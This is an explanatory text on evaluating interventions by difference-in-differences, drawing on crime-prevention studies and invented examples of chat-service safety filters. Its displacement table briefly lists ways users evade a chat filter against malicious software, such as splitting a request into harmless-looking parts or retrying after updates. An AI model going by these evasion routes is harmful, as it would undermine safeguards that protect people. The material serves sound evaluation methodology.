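In their 2004 reply, Farrington and Welsh argued, among other things, that the sum of reciprocals can overstate the variance because it treats the counts before and after as unrelated. The same offenders often commit crimes against the same victims in both periods, so the two counts tend to be high or low together. In the model, part of each shock lasts through both periods and cancels out when the periods are compared. Their corrected formula subtracts an amount for this correlation. Marchant replies that most of the 13 studies counted crimes in an area without following individuals, so the correlation from the Dudley survey has no clear meaning for them.

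In *Effects of Improved Street Lighting on Crime*, Welsh and Farrington (2008) later defended a much smaller factor. They consider a Poisson process plausible because mathematical models of criminal careers have relied on it for 30 years, though they accept that changing outside conditions may cause overdispersion. Farrington had estimated the factor from monthly crime counts and found that it rose with the number of crimes N, according to the equation D = 0.0008 × N + 1.2. The areas in the lighting studies averaged about 445 crimes, which gives a factor of 1.56. Welsh and Farrington consider even this an overestimate, because seasonal variation affects monthly counts but not yearly totals. Applied to the Kansas City patrols, their equation gives an interval of 0.33 to 0.71, hardly wider than the one for independent events.

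Monthly counts can also make the uncertainty look too small. If a gang is active for a whole year, every month's count is high, and the months may differ little from one another. The variation within the year then looks small, although the annual total is far above normal. Seasons inflate the monthly estimate of variation and long-lasting shocks deflate it, and Welsh and Farrington adjust for neither.

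#### A factor for this design

Marchant's figure of 15 is probably too high for a difference-in-differences, because he measured the whole change in each comparison area, including any part it shared with the treated area. A shared change is part of the period level and cancels out. Neither side raises this point in the exchange. In New Orleans, which has a factor of 47, Welsh and Farrington report that night-time crime fell by similar amounts in both areas. Burglary was falling across the 124 areas, which would raise their factor too.

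The spread of the 13 ratios of ratios avoids this problem, because shared changes cancel out in each one. In Marchant's reconstruction of the review, the heterogeneity statistic Q, a standard measure of that spread, is 58. If crimes were independent and lighting had the same effect everywhere, Q would be about 12. Dividing 58 by 12 suggests a factor of 4.8, which happens to be the value at which the Kansas City result loses significance. Real differences in the effect of lighting would also increase the spread, so the factor could be lower. With only 13 studies, the data are compatible with a factor from about 2.5 to 13.

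Applying Marchant's calculation to Kansas City's control beat and the seven beats that adjoin the treated one gives an average factor of 1.8 and an interval of 0.31 to 0.76 for the ratio of ratios. However, the patrols might have affected the adjoining beats, and eight pairs of counts leave a range of roughly 0.8 to 6.7 for the factor. The relative fall in gun crime therefore looks more likely than not to exceed the treated beat's ordinary fluctuations, but this conclusion depends on data from the other beats and on assumptions about them.

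### When the events are rare

Serious incidents are often too rare for any of these formulas. In an invented example, a laboratory records three serious incidents in the year before it introduces a safety measure and none in the year after. A similar laboratory without the measure records two in each year. The ratio of ratios is zero, which looks like complete success, but the sum of reciprocals is undefined because it includes 1/0.

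An exact test avoids the approximation. The treated laboratory had three incidents and the control had four, and two of these seven happened in the second year. If the measure did nothing and the incidents were independent, any two of the seven were equally likely to be the ones in the second year. The probability that both came from the control laboratory is then 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.29. This is the one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the measure if it has no effect.

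If the control laboratory still had two incidents a year, incidents at the treated laboratory would have to fall from 12 to none for the p-value to reach 0.05. Having more incidents at the control would help only a little. Even if their number were so large and steady that it added no uncertainty, each of the three incidents at the treated laboratory would still have had an even chance of falling in the first year if the measure had no effect, so the p-value would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. Even then, the treated laboratory would need at least five incidents in the first year for a fall to zero to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Welsh and Farrington excluded lighting studies with fewer than 20 crimes before the change, and thought that even 20 was probably too low.

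In Kansas City, drive-by shootings fell from 7 to 1 in the treated beat and rose from 6 to 12 in the control. The same exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.015, but it requires independent events, and some of those shootings may have been reprisals for others. The same problem can arise in the laboratory example. If one person caused all three incidents at the treated laboratory, that laboratory had only one independent event before the measure and none after, and the p-value rises from 0.29 to 0.6.

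## Regression to the mean, and how matching can add to it

Unit-level shocks make an estimate uncertain, and they also bias it when someone picks the treated unit because it had a bad period. A company is most likely to add a filter after a quarter with unusually many harmful outputs. Some of what made that quarter unusual will have passed by the next one, so the count tends to fall even without the filter. This pattern is called *regression to the mean*. Francis Galton noticed it in the late nineteenth century when he compared the heights of parents and their children. The children of very tall parents were tall too, but on average they were closer to ordinary height.

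### How far a high count should fall

Write m for a unit's long-run mean and x for its latest count, which is therefore x − m above the mean. Suppose that the mean and the spread of the counts stay the same over time, and that successive counts have a correlation of r. The best straight-line prediction of the next deviation from the mean is then r times the last one, so

expected next count = m + r(x − m)

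A unit with an unusually high count should lose a share 1 − r of its excess over the mean by the next count. It should keep the whole excess when r = 1, because whatever raised the count lasts, and none of it when r = 0. An unusually low count tends to rise for the same reason.

Chat service A went from 140 harmful outputs to 84 when it added its filter. Suppose that its long-run mean is 100 and that r is 0.5. Without the filter, its expected count in the second quarter is 100 + 0.5 × (140 − 100) = 120, so regression to the mean would account for 20 of the 56 fewer harmful outputs.

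### What the control unit cancels, and what matching adds

A control unit can remove this problem if the evaluator picks it under the same conditions. Suppose a second service also has a mean of 100 and has also just recorded 140. If the filter does nothing, both services should fall by 20, to 120, and the difference-in-differences should be zero. A control with a mean of 100 that has just recorded 100 would not help, because it should stay at 100 while service A falls.

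The long-run means have to be equal as well as the counts. Suppose that service B normally has 160 harmful outputs a quarter, and that its first-quarter count of 140 was unusually low. Its expected count for the second quarter is then 160 + 0.5 × (140 − 160) = 150, which is what it recorded.

| | Long-run mean | Quarter before | Expected quarter after | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 100 | 140 | 120 | −20 |
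| Service B | 160 | 140 | 150 | +10 |

The difference-in-differences is −30 even with a filter that does nothing. For any two units matched on the same count x, the false effect is

(1 − r)(treated mean − x) − (1 − r)(control mean − x) = (1 − r)(treated mean − control mean)

The count x cancels out, so the result depends on the gap between the long-run means and how quickly deviations fade. Here it is 0.5 × (100 − 160) = −30. Regression alone therefore accounts for 30 of the estimated 66 harmful outputs prevented, leaving 36. If the filter had no effect, the ratio of ratios would be 0.80. Dividing the observed 0.56 by this gives 0.70, a relative fall of 30 per cent instead of 44.

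Matching caused this error. If the evaluator had compared the two services in ordinary quarters, with A at 100 and B at 160, regression to the mean would not have moved either figure. They matched at 140 only because A was having a bad quarter and B a good one. B's rise of 10 was a return toward its normal level, although it looked like a market-wide change that A had escaped.

### When matching helps

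Simulations by Jamie Daw and Laura Hatfield, described in a blog post by Garrido, a health-services researcher, show the same error in large groups. The simulated intervention had no effect. When the treated and control groups differed in level but not in trend, an ordinary difference-in-differences correctly found no effect, but matching on the earlier level produced a false one. The error grew as the gap between the groups widened and as the correlation between periods weakened, as the formula above implies.

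Garrido's example is a counselling programme for bereaved spouses. The hospitals that offer it have lower satisfaction scores than nearby hospitals that don't. An evaluator who matches spouses on their scores before the death keeps the more satisfied people from the hospitals with counselling and the less satisfied from the hospitals without it. Each set's scores then move back towards the average for its group of hospitals, so counselling seems to have lowered satisfaction.

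Ryan (2018), in *Well‐Balanced or too Matchy–Matchy*, cited results in which matching on earlier levels reduced the error. Daw and Hatfield ran further simulations and traced the disagreement to how units come to be treated. Matching can help when all the units belong to one population and some receive the measure because of their past values. Garrido's example is a health system that gives technical assistance to every provider below a certain score. An untreated provider with an equally low score should improve about as much as an assisted provider would have without the assistance. Matching can do harm when the treated and control units come from different populations, such as two states or two sets of hospitals.

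In their reply, *Matching in Difference‐in‐Differences*, Daw and Hatfield (2018) argue that the conditions under which matching does harm are common. A large error requires a large, stable gap in level and only a modest correlation over time. They add that evaluators are more tempted to match as the risk grows, because a large gap prompts them to match.

A single pair can belong to either case, or partly to both, and we can't tell which from two equal counts. For example, A's company may have added the filter because of a bad quarter, while B serves different customers and has always had more harmful outputs.

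Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, worked out the trade-off when the matched and unmatched comparisons are both somewhat wrong. In their model, a hidden trait affects the outcome, and its influence can change over time, which breaks parallel trends. Matching on the earlier outcome partly balances the hidden trait. How well depends on the outcome's *reliability*, which takes the place of r and is the share of the outcome's variation that comes from lasting traits rather than noise.

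In the simplest version of the model, an unmatched comparison is wrong by the amount the gap between the groups would have changed without the measure. A matched comparison is wrong by the later gap, also without the measure, multiplied by (1 − reliability). Suppose the reliability is 0.8 and the gap would have grown from 20 to 60. The unmatched estimate is then off by 40 and the matched one by 12. If the gap would instead have been 60 in both periods, the unmatched estimate would be right and the matched one would still be off by 12.

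Ham and Miratrix applied this to a study of how losing a head teacher affects pupils' mathematics scores, using data on 2,400 public schools in Missouri. Scores had already been falling in the schools that were about to lose their heads, so parallel trends did not hold before matching. They concluded that matching on school characteristics and earlier scores had probably reduced the error, and that the harmful effect found in the original study was therefore more credible.

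*Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019), another simulation study, found that a test for parallel trends in a matched sample does not reliably show whether the matching succeeded. It recommends reporting the matched and unmatched estimates side by side.

### How large the effect is in practice

To measure regression, a researcher needs units that were chosen for their high values and then left untreated. *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial with 60 such units. The researchers worked with police commanders to draw small patrol areas around the city's most violent street corners. They ranked 120 areas by violent crime in 2006 to 2008, giving recent years more weight, and divided the ranking into pairs. They then randomly chose one area in each pair for foot patrols, apart from one swap that the commanders requested.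 New officers patrolled the 60 treated areas for up to 16 hours a day, five days a week, and the researchers compared about three months of patrols in 2009 with the three months before.

Violent crimes fell from 359 to 306 in the patrolled areas and rose from 296 to 327 in the others, a ratio of ratios of 0.77. For the areas without patrols, the researchers' regression gives

expected later count = 1.585 + 0.783 × earlier count

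An unpatrolled area with 11 violent crimes in the first three months would be expected to have 10.2 in the next three, while one with 3 would be expected to have 3.9. The fall from 11 to 10.2 understates the regression, because violent crime in the unpatrolled areas rose by 10 per cent overall. If an evaluator had compared one area with 11 crimes to the average unpatrolled area, the expected ratio of ratios would have been (10.2 ÷ 11) ÷ (327 ÷ 296) = 0.84, a relative fall of 16 per cent with no patrols in either place.

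Regression also affected the trial. By chance, the patrolled areas started with more violent crime, 6.0 crimes per area against 4.9 in the unpatrolled areas. Ratcliffe and colleagues estimate that the patrolled areas had about 91 fewer crimes than if crime had risen there as it did elsewhere. Applying the equation for unpatrolled areas to the higher starting level reduces this to about 70. When the researchers adjusted for each area's starting count, the average effect of the patrols was no longer statistically significant. They then let the effect vary with the starting count, and found significantly less violent crime in patrolled areas that had started with six or more crimes. For an area that started with 11 crimes, they estimate 6.2 with patrols and 10.2 without. Someone who saw only the patrolled area would credit the patrols with preventing 4.8 crimes, but 0.8 of that drop would have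 happened without them.

#### The argument about large and small areas

The size of regression to the mean was also part of the dispute over street lighting. The relit areas usually had more crime to begin with than the comparison areas, so Marchant objected that crime there would have fallen even without the new lights. Farrington and Welsh replied in 2006 with figures for 250 Basic Command Units, which are large police districts. Regression to the mean changed the districts' crime counts by only a few per cent between 2002/03 and 2003/04, so the two reviewers did not consider it a problem.

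In *Crime Reduction*, a set of lecture slides that reports their argument, Marchant (2006) replies that these police districts record about ten times as many crimes as the areas in the lighting studies, and that counts in large areas are steadier. He puts the year-to-year correlation at about 0.95 for the police districts, but at about 0.8 for burglary in 124 smaller areas. If the average of all the areas is used in place of each area's own long-run mean, an area loses 5 per cent of its excess over that average in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Marchant calls the resulting effect comparable to the one claimed for lighting.

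Whether he is right depends on how unequal the two areas were at the start. By his figures, the relit area's crime rate was 1.40 times the comparison area's in Dudley and 2.51 times in Stoke-on-Trent. The table applies the formula to those two ratios, assuming that the relit area was as far above the average for such places as the comparison area was below it. The last column uses the correlation among Philadelphia's unpatrolled areas, which works out at about 0.6.

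| Starting ratio of crime rates | r = 0.95 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (Dudley) | 2% false fall | 7% | 13% |
| 2.51 (Stoke-on-Trent) | 5% | 18% | 32% |

The lighting review estimated an average relative fall of about 20 per cent. At Marchant's correlation of 0.8, regression could produce nearly all of that fall in a pair as unequal as Stoke's, but only about a third of it in a pair like Dudley's. The correlation of 0.6 is probably too low for either town, since the Philadelphia areas had only about five violent crimes each and such small counts vary a lot by chance. Farrington and Welsh's estimate of a few per cent comes from areas much larger than the ones they reviewed. Marchant's argument is stronger, although he acknowledges that nobody knows the correlation for the lighting studies.

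Marchant also demonstrates regression to the mean directly, by dividing the 124 areas into those with burglary rates above and below the average in the first year. By the next year, burglaries had fallen by an average of 71 per area in the high group and risen by an average of 6 in the low group. Some of the fall reflects a general decline in burglary, which would remove more crimes from areas that had more of them, but a general decline cannot explain the rise in the low group.

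### Kansas City with an earlier baseline

The Kansas City planners used drive-by shootings from one high year, 1991, both to decide to target gun crime and to choose the control beat. The two beats had 24 and 25 drive-by shootings that year, or about 12 each per half-year, but only 7 and 6 in the half-year before the patrols. The counts had roughly halved in both beats before the patrols began, as one would expect when two units are picked for the same high value.

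The fall in both beats helps the study more than it hurts it. A control picked under the same conditions should fall along with the treated beat, and the fall came before the period the researchers used as their baseline. During the patrols, beat 242 went back up to 12, its usual rate in 1991, while beat 144 fell to 1. With 1991 as the baseline, the ratio of ratios for drive-by shootings is 0.09 instead of 0.07.

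The estimate for all gun crime is more sensitive. For 1991, Sherman and colleagues list 183 firearm crimes in beat 144 and 252 in beat 242. The first row below shows those figures scaled down to 29 weeks.

| Gun crimes per 29 weeks | Beat 144 (treated) | Beat 242 (control) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 average | 102 | 140 |
| Just before the patrols | 169 | 184 |
| During the patrols | 86 | 192 |

Gun crime just before the patrols was 66 per cent above its 1991 average in the treated beat (Beat 144), but only 31 per cent above it in the control. With the 1991 average as the baseline, the ratio of ratios is (86 ÷ 102) ÷ (192 ÷ 140) = 0.62, a relative fall of 38 per cent instead of 51. Gun crime in Beat 144 alone fell by 16 per cent instead of 49. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of ratios is 0.45 to 0.85 if crimes are independent events. The result stops being statistically significant at an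 overdispersion factor of about 2.3, compared with 4.8 for the original estimate.

Using 169 and 184 as the baseline assumes that whatever had raised gun crime in each beat would have lasted (r = 1). Using 102 and 140 assumes that it would have vanished completely (r = 0). With r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.54.

The 1991 baseline may be unreliable for three reasons. The "firearms-related crimes" in the 1991 figures may not follow the same definition as the "gun crimes" in the main comparison. The 1991 figures also cover a full year, while the patrols ran from July to January. Finally, gun crime began to rise in both beats in mid-1991, so the average for that year includes months from before the rise, and 102 is too low if the rise was going to last.

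Sherman and colleagues also break down the gun crimes in each beat from July 1991 to July 1993, which avoids the problem of definitions. The totals are 468 for beat 144 and 712 for the control beat. Subtracting the counts for the two 29-week periods leaves 213 and 336 gun crimes in the other 46 weeks, half of those weeks in late 1991 and half in the first part of 1993. Using those weeks as the baseline gives a ratio of ratios of 0.71. (The separate offences listed for beat 144 add up to only 458, which would make it 0.74.) This baseline could also be too low for beat 144, because half of it covers the months just after the patrols stopped, when their effect may have lingered.

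Nobody chose beat 144 because of its gun crime in the spring of 1992, so accidental highs and lows in the baseline would cancel out over many such studies, but they do not cancel out in a single study. Gun crime fell in the treated beat relative to the control whichever baseline one uses. The size of the fall is much less certain, and estimates range from about a quarter to a half.

### A fall that may be a real effect

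Gun crime in beat 144 began to fall a month before the patrols started. This could be regression to the mean after an unusually bad spring, or an early effect of the police visits to residents. Smith, Clarke and Pease, in *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, use the term *anticipatory benefits* for falls in crime before a measure starts, typically because offenders have heard about it or think it is already in operation.

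A search of the literature on crime prevention found 211 projects, of which 52 had data detailed enough to show an early fall. In 22 of the 52, crime fell before the project started. At a group of car parks in Vancouver, crime dropped after bicycle patrols were announced but before they began. In Burnley, in the north of England, the decline began a month before the first security camera went up, and the last three-quarters of the cameras brought only a trivial further fall.

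The figure of 22 out of 52 shows that early falls are common, but not that publicity causes them. Regression is one of ten explanations that Smith and colleagues list. Others include that police over-record crime to win funding, that a project starts when crime is at a seasonal peak, and that parts of it begin before the official date. Reports on only seven of the 22 projects gave a reason for the early fall or enough information to suggest one. If authorities act when crime is at its worst, regression would produce many early falls even without publicity.

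The Kansas City baseline of 169 gun crimes is too high if the spring of 1992 was an unlucky peak, and too low if word of the crackdown had already reduced gun crime in June.

The timing of publicity can help to separate its effect from regression to the mean. In Stockton, in the north of England, police used decoy cars to catch thieves for a while before they publicised the scheme, and vehicle crime fell more sharply once the publicity began. Regression to the mean would not explain a second drop at that moment. Comparison with untreated units that had an equally bad period but no announcement would also help. If they improved just as early, publicity is unlikely to be the cause. In Kansas City, the door-to-door visits and the possible peak came in the same few months, and only one beat had the visits, so we cannot separate the two explanations using these data.

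### Remedies

Road-safety engineers have long faced this problem, because they tend to rebuild junctions after a run of accidents. The Transportation Research Board's *Illustration of Regression to the Mean* lists three remedies: several years of data before and after the change, comparison groups, and a statistical adjustment called *empirical Bayes*.

A longer baseline helps because good and bad periods partly cancel out. Ham and Miratrix show that matching on several earlier periods raises reliability. In their model, if one quarter has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four quarters has a reliability of 0.8. For two services whose means differ by 60, the false effect that matching creates falls from 30 to 12. A full year of data would also probably have shown that A and B were not alike. But old data may describe conditions that no longer hold, as the first half of 1991 may in Kansas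 City.

The evaluator can also select the units on data from one period and use a later period as the baseline, when much of the regression has already happened. Ratcliffe and colleagues did this in Philadelphia, choosing areas on data from 2006 to 2008 and measuring change from the spring of 2009. Suppose the evaluator picks A and B because both recorded 140, but the filter starts a quarter later. Their expected counts are 120 and 150 in the new baseline quarter, and 110 and 155 in the quarter after that if each deviation halves again. The false effect is then −15 instead of −30. It would disappear if deviations lasted only one quarter.

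Empirical Bayes adjusts the baseline count itself. The evaluator takes a weighted average of the unit's own count and the average for similar units, with more weight on the unit's own count when lasting differences between units are large compared with chance variation. In an invented example, services like A average 100 harmful outputs a quarter, and the variance of their counts is 500. If harmful outputs were independent events, chance would account for 100 of that variance and lasting differences between services for the other 400. The weight on A's own count would be 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, and the adjusted baseline would be

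0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 100 = 132

If unit-level shocks add another 150 to the chance variation, lasting differences account for only 250. The weight drops to 0.5 and the baseline to 120, as in the earlier calculation. A's fall to 84 is then 30 per cent instead of 40.

The evaluator has to adjust B in the same way, and the result depends on which services the evaluator treats as similar to B. If services like B average 160 and the weight is again 0.5, B's baseline becomes 150 and the false effect disappears. If the evaluator puts A and B in the same group, their equal counts give equal baselines, and the whole false effect of −30 remains. To choose the group, the evaluator must decide whether A and B belong to one population or two, which takes data on other services or a longer record of these two.

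## Displacement of harm to places or services left untreated

The assumption of no interference fails if the filter on service A leads some people to take the same requests to service B. Criminologists call this shift *displacement* and have studied it for decades, because people often object that extra policing in one area only moves crime to another.

### Forms of displacement, and its opposite

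Harm can move in ways other than from one place to another. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Diffusion of benefits* lists six types of displacement. The table illustrates them with burglars who encounter new gates across the alleys behind a row of houses, and with users of a chat service that has added a filter against malicious software. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, part of a guide for police, uses the gates to illustrate changes of target, method and type of crime. The other examples are invented.

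| What changes | Burglars after the gates | Users after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Go to streets without gates | Go to another service |
| Time | Come when residents leave the gates open | Try again after the next update |
| Target | Break into businesses instead of homes | Ask for code to attack phones instead of computers |
| Method | Enter through the front of the house | Split the request into harmless-looking parts |
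| Type of crime | Rob people nearby | Ask for fraudulent emails |
| Offender | Leave the area to other burglars | Leave the trade to other programmers |

A control unit can show only displacement from one place to another, and only if the harm moves to that unit. Most other kinds of displacement happen within the treated unit, and the evaluator will miss them if the count covers too few months or too narrow a category of harm.

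A measure can also reduce harm where nobody applied it, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*. Offenders may overestimate how far the measure reaches, or decide that the remaining opportunities are no longer worth the effort. If police arrest someone who burgled houses in two districts, both districts benefit, although the Australian Institute of Criminology notes that the usual definition excludes this effect.

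Whether to expect displacement or diffusion of benefits depends partly on why people offend. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, contrast two theories. If lasting conditions such as unemployment drive people to crime, those who find one opportunity blocked will look for another. If people weigh effort, risk and reward each time, some of the crimes will not be worth committing elsewhere. Displacement and diffusion can also happen together, with crime rising on one side of a treated area and falling on the other.

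### How displacement enters the estimate twice

Suppose that services A and B both start at 140 harmful outputs and that nothing else changes. The filter prevents 40 harmful outputs at A, but 20 of them reappear at B. A then records 100 and B records 160, and the difference-in-differences is

(100 − 140) − (160 − 140) = −60

The two services together had 280 harmful outputs before the filter and 260 after it, a net reduction of 20. The estimate of 60 is three times too large because it adds the 20 displaced outputs to the filtered service's reduction of 40 instead of subtracting them.

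If the filter prevents N harmful outputs at the treated service A and a share d of them moves to the control service B, the estimated benefit is N(1 + d), but the net reduction is N(1 − d). If all of them move to B, the estimated benefit is 2N even though the net reduction is zero.

Diffusion causes the opposite error, making the measure look less effective than it is. If A's count falls by 40, and B's falls by 20 because users assume B has the same filter, the estimate is −20, but the total reduction is 60.

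The four counts don't show which of these happened. In the original example, the estimate was −66, but if B's ten extra harmful outputs all came from A, the filter prevented only 46 overall.

An evaluation of a police operation in Canberra had the same problem with real data. For 18 weeks in 2001, police in the Australian Capital Territory targeted prolific burglars and patrolled places with many burglaries. The Australian Institute of Criminology compared the territory with the surrounding part of New South Wales over about two years before the operation and about 20 months from its start. Burglaries fell from 144 to 114 a week in the territory and from 54 to 49 in the surrounding area.

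The Institute sees the fall in burglary in the surrounding area as a possible diffusion of benefits. If the operation caused the whole fall in both places, it prevented 30 burglaries a week in Canberra and 5 in the surrounding area, or 35 in total. But if the fall in the surrounding area reflects a regional decline of 9 per cent, burglary in Canberra would have fallen to about 131 a week anyway, and the operation prevented about 17 a week.

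The Institute argues against a regional trend because burglary in the surrounding area did not predict burglary in the territory, but noise in the weekly counts could easily hide a slow decline. Burglary in the surrounding area did not fall until after the operation ended, which would fit either a delayed benefit or a regional decline that began in the middle of 2001. A third area, too far away for Canberra's burglars to reach, would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

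### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a measure that uses three areas. Besides the treated area, the evaluator counts crimes in a *buffer* area, where displaced crime would be likely to go, and in a control area that shows the general trend. Write T, D and C for the counts in the treated, buffer and control areas, with 0 for before and 1 for after. The *weighted displacement quotient* is then

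WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) ÷ (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

The formula is easier to interpret after multiplying the top and bottom by C₁:

WDQ = (D₁ − D₀ × C₁/C₀) ÷ (T₁ − T₀ × C₁/C₀)

D₀ × C₁/C₀ is the count the buffer would have reached if it had changed by the same percentage as the control. The numerator is therefore the number of crimes in the buffer above what the control's trend predicts. The denominator is the same calculation for the treated area, and it is negative when crime there fell by more than the trend.

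A quotient of −0.5 means that half of the crimes prevented in the treated area reappeared in the buffer. A value below −1 means that displacement outweighed the benefit. A positive value suggests diffusion, where the benefit spread to the buffer, and a value above 1 means that the buffer benefited more than the treated area. Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the treated area, since otherwise there was nothing to displace.

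Suppose a third chat service, C, works only in a language that users of A and B don't speak, and its count of harmful outputs stayed at 140. In that case the market was flat, so B's ten extra harmful outputs came from A. The quotient is 10 ÷ (−56) = −0.18.

A companion measure, the *total net effect*, adds up what the measure prevented in both areas. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* defines it as

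TNE = (T₀ × C₁/C₀ − T₁) + (D₀ × C₁/C₀ − D₁)

For the chat services this is 56 − 10 = 46.

### The beats around the Kansas City patrols

The Kansas City researchers tested the seven beats bordering beat 144 separately and concluded that there was no measurable displacement. Gun crimes in the seven beats combined rose 7 per cent, from 764 in the 29 weeks before the patrols to 816 during them.

Sherman and colleagues wrote before the quotient existed, so the values below are newly calculated from their counts, with two controls. The "rest of the city" excludes beat 144 and its seven neighbours.

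| | Beat 242 as control | Rest of the city as control |
|---|---|---|
| Gun crimes in the control, before and during | 184 and 192 | 3,426 and 3,385 |
| Gun crimes below the trend in beat 144 | 90 | 81 |
| Gun crimes above the trend in the adjoining beats | 19 | 61 |
| Weighted displacement quotient | −0.21 | −0.76 |

About a fifth of the prevented gun crimes reappeared in the adjoining beats if beat 242 is the control, leaving a net reduction of roughly 70 gun crimes. If the control is the rest of the city, three-quarters reappeared and the net reduction is about 20. The fall in beat 144 looks similar either way, but the adjoining beats had many more gun crimes, so a small difference in the assumed trend greatly changes the estimate for them.

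The rest of the city is probably the better guide to the trend for these seven beats, because its count is far larger and varies less by chance. But the excess of 61 gun crimes is still very uncertain. If gun crimes are independent events, its 95 per cent interval runs from −23 to +156, so the data are consistent both with no displacement and with displacement of all 81 gun crimes that the patrols prevented. With an overdispersion factor of 3.6, the lower of the two values from the street-lighting dispute, the interval runs from −92 to +250.

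The study had little chance of detecting displacement. If all 81 gun crimes had moved to the adjoining beats, those beats would have had 11 per cent more gun crimes than expected. Even if gun crimes were independent events, a test on the beats' combined count would have found a significant rise less than half the time. The study tested each beat separately, which made detection harder still. Spread evenly, the 81 gun crimes would have added about 12 to each beat, but the change in a typical beat varies by about 15 through chance alone.

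The data also don't show whether the patrols reduced gun crime overall in beat 144 and its neighbours. Together, these beats had about 20 fewer gun crimes than if they had followed the trend in the rest of the city, with an interval from 108 fewer to 78 more, again assuming independent events.

The falls in beats 141 and 143 estimated by the time-series models suggest diffusion instead. But the overtime officers did some of their patrols outside beat 144. If they patrolled 141 or 143, a fall there would be partly a direct effect of those patrols.

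Two-thirds of the people arrested for carrying guns in beat 144 lived outside it, so displacement and diffusion are both plausible. People who travel into a beat can travel elsewhere instead, and arresting them may prevent crimes wherever they usually go.

Gun crime fell from 182 to 141 in beats 141 and 142 combined, but rose from 582 to 675 in the other five beats. The patrols could have reduced gun crime in some beats and increased it in others, but someone who divides the beats after seeing the counts can find evidence for either effect.

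### Reviews of policing studies

Bowers and colleagues searched for evaluations of policing focused on small areas and found 44 with crime counts for at least one nearby area. The original researchers reported displacement in 39 per cent of these studies and none in 55 per cent. They reported diffusion of benefits in 43 per cent. In another 52 per cent, it was unknown whether diffusion had occurred, mainly because nobody had looked for it.

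Sixteen studies had enough data to combine. Some reported figures for several crime types or nearby areas, so Bowers and colleagues calculated the average effect twice, first with the figures most favourable to the police and then with the least favourable. The table shows the inverse of their ratios, so a value below 1 means a relative fall in crime.

| Figures used | Treated areas | Nearby areas |
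|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Least favourable | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Crime in nearby areas fell relative to the controls in both calculations, but the fall was statistically significant only in the favourable one. The usual standard errors were doubled to allow for overdispersion, which multiplies the variance by 4. On average, these studies suggest some diffusion of benefits or no change, which is evidence against large displacement as a general rule.

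Eleven of the 16 studies used the same control for both the treated area and the nearby area. If crime in that control rises by chance, both areas seem to improve by comparison, and the measure appears to have worked with a diffusion of benefits. Displaced crime entering the control has the same effect, and this error always favours the measure.

In Kansas City, one of the 11, Bowers and colleagues counted both the adjoining beats and the rest of the police force's area as places where gun crime from the patrolled beat might have moved, with beat 242 as the control. Gun crime fell by 1 per cent in the rest of the city and rose by 4 per cent in beat 242, so the rest of the city appears to have benefited from patrols in one beat. This apparent benefit depends largely on eight extra gun crimes in beat 242.

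Other reviews also report little displacement. Bowers and colleagues cite a 2009 review of measures such as better locks, cameras and closed streets. It drew 574 observations from 102 evaluations and found displacement in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent. Such counts give equal weight to strong and weak evidence. Braga and Weisburd quote a 2018 review by Weisburd and Majmundar, which concluded that policing crime hot spots tends to spread benefits to nearby places.

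Whitworth and McLennan (2010), in *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area-based interventions*, applied the quotient to the New Deal for Communities, a programme that spent about £50 million over ten years in each of 39 deprived areas of England. They drew five 200-metre-wide rings around each area and measured trends in the wider district, excluding the areas and rings. They report virtually no displacement and fairly widespread diffusion.

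Whitworth and McLennan's first step weakens this conclusion. To find falls in crime that could have spread, they made 576 comparisons, one for each combination of 36 areas, four types of crime and four pairs of successive years. They counted a fall as robust if it lay beyond the 85th percentile of the changes they expected without the programme. By that standard, chance alone should produce about 86 robust falls, and they found 77. They used this lenient threshold because they thought real effects would be hard to detect, partly because many control areas had programmes of their own. But many of the 77 falls may have had nothing to do with the programme. If burglary fell because a local burglar moved away, it probably fell in the surrounding ring too, and the quotient would show this as diffusion.

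### The Bogotá trial

In 2016, Bogotá tested more intensive policing on a much larger scale. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, worked with the city to choose 1,919 stretches of street, each between two junctions, with moderate to high crime. A lottery assigned 756 to receive extra police patrols for eight months and 201 to receive better municipal services, such as lighting and clean-up. Seventy-five streets received both. Police usually spent 92 minutes a day on the patrolled streets, and the extra patrols added 77 minutes.

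The city moved officers between streets instead of hiring more. Each patrol area had about 130 streets, so doubling the time on two of them took little from the others. Moving police away from untreated streets could itself raise crime there, which would look like displacement.

To avoid the double error, Blattman and colleagues grouped the untreated streets by distance from the nearest treated street (under 250 metres, 250 to 500, and more than 500). They first tested whether crime differed between these groups, then used the streets that seemed unaffected as controls. They also measured crime on 77,848 streets that were not in the lottery but lay within 250 metres of a street that was.

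Streets near the centre of a high-crime district are close to a treated street under almost any lottery result, so ordinary standard errors would be too small. The researchers therefore reran the lottery many times on a computer to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

The two measures together prevented an estimated 100 reported crimes on the treated streets. When changes on nearby streets are included, the estimated net effect is an increase of about 800 reported crimes across the city, or 2 per cent. This implies about 900 more crimes on nearby streets, nine times the estimated direct benefit. That increase is only about one crime for every 86 streets over eight months, which is too small for any evaluator to detect on one street or a handful of them.

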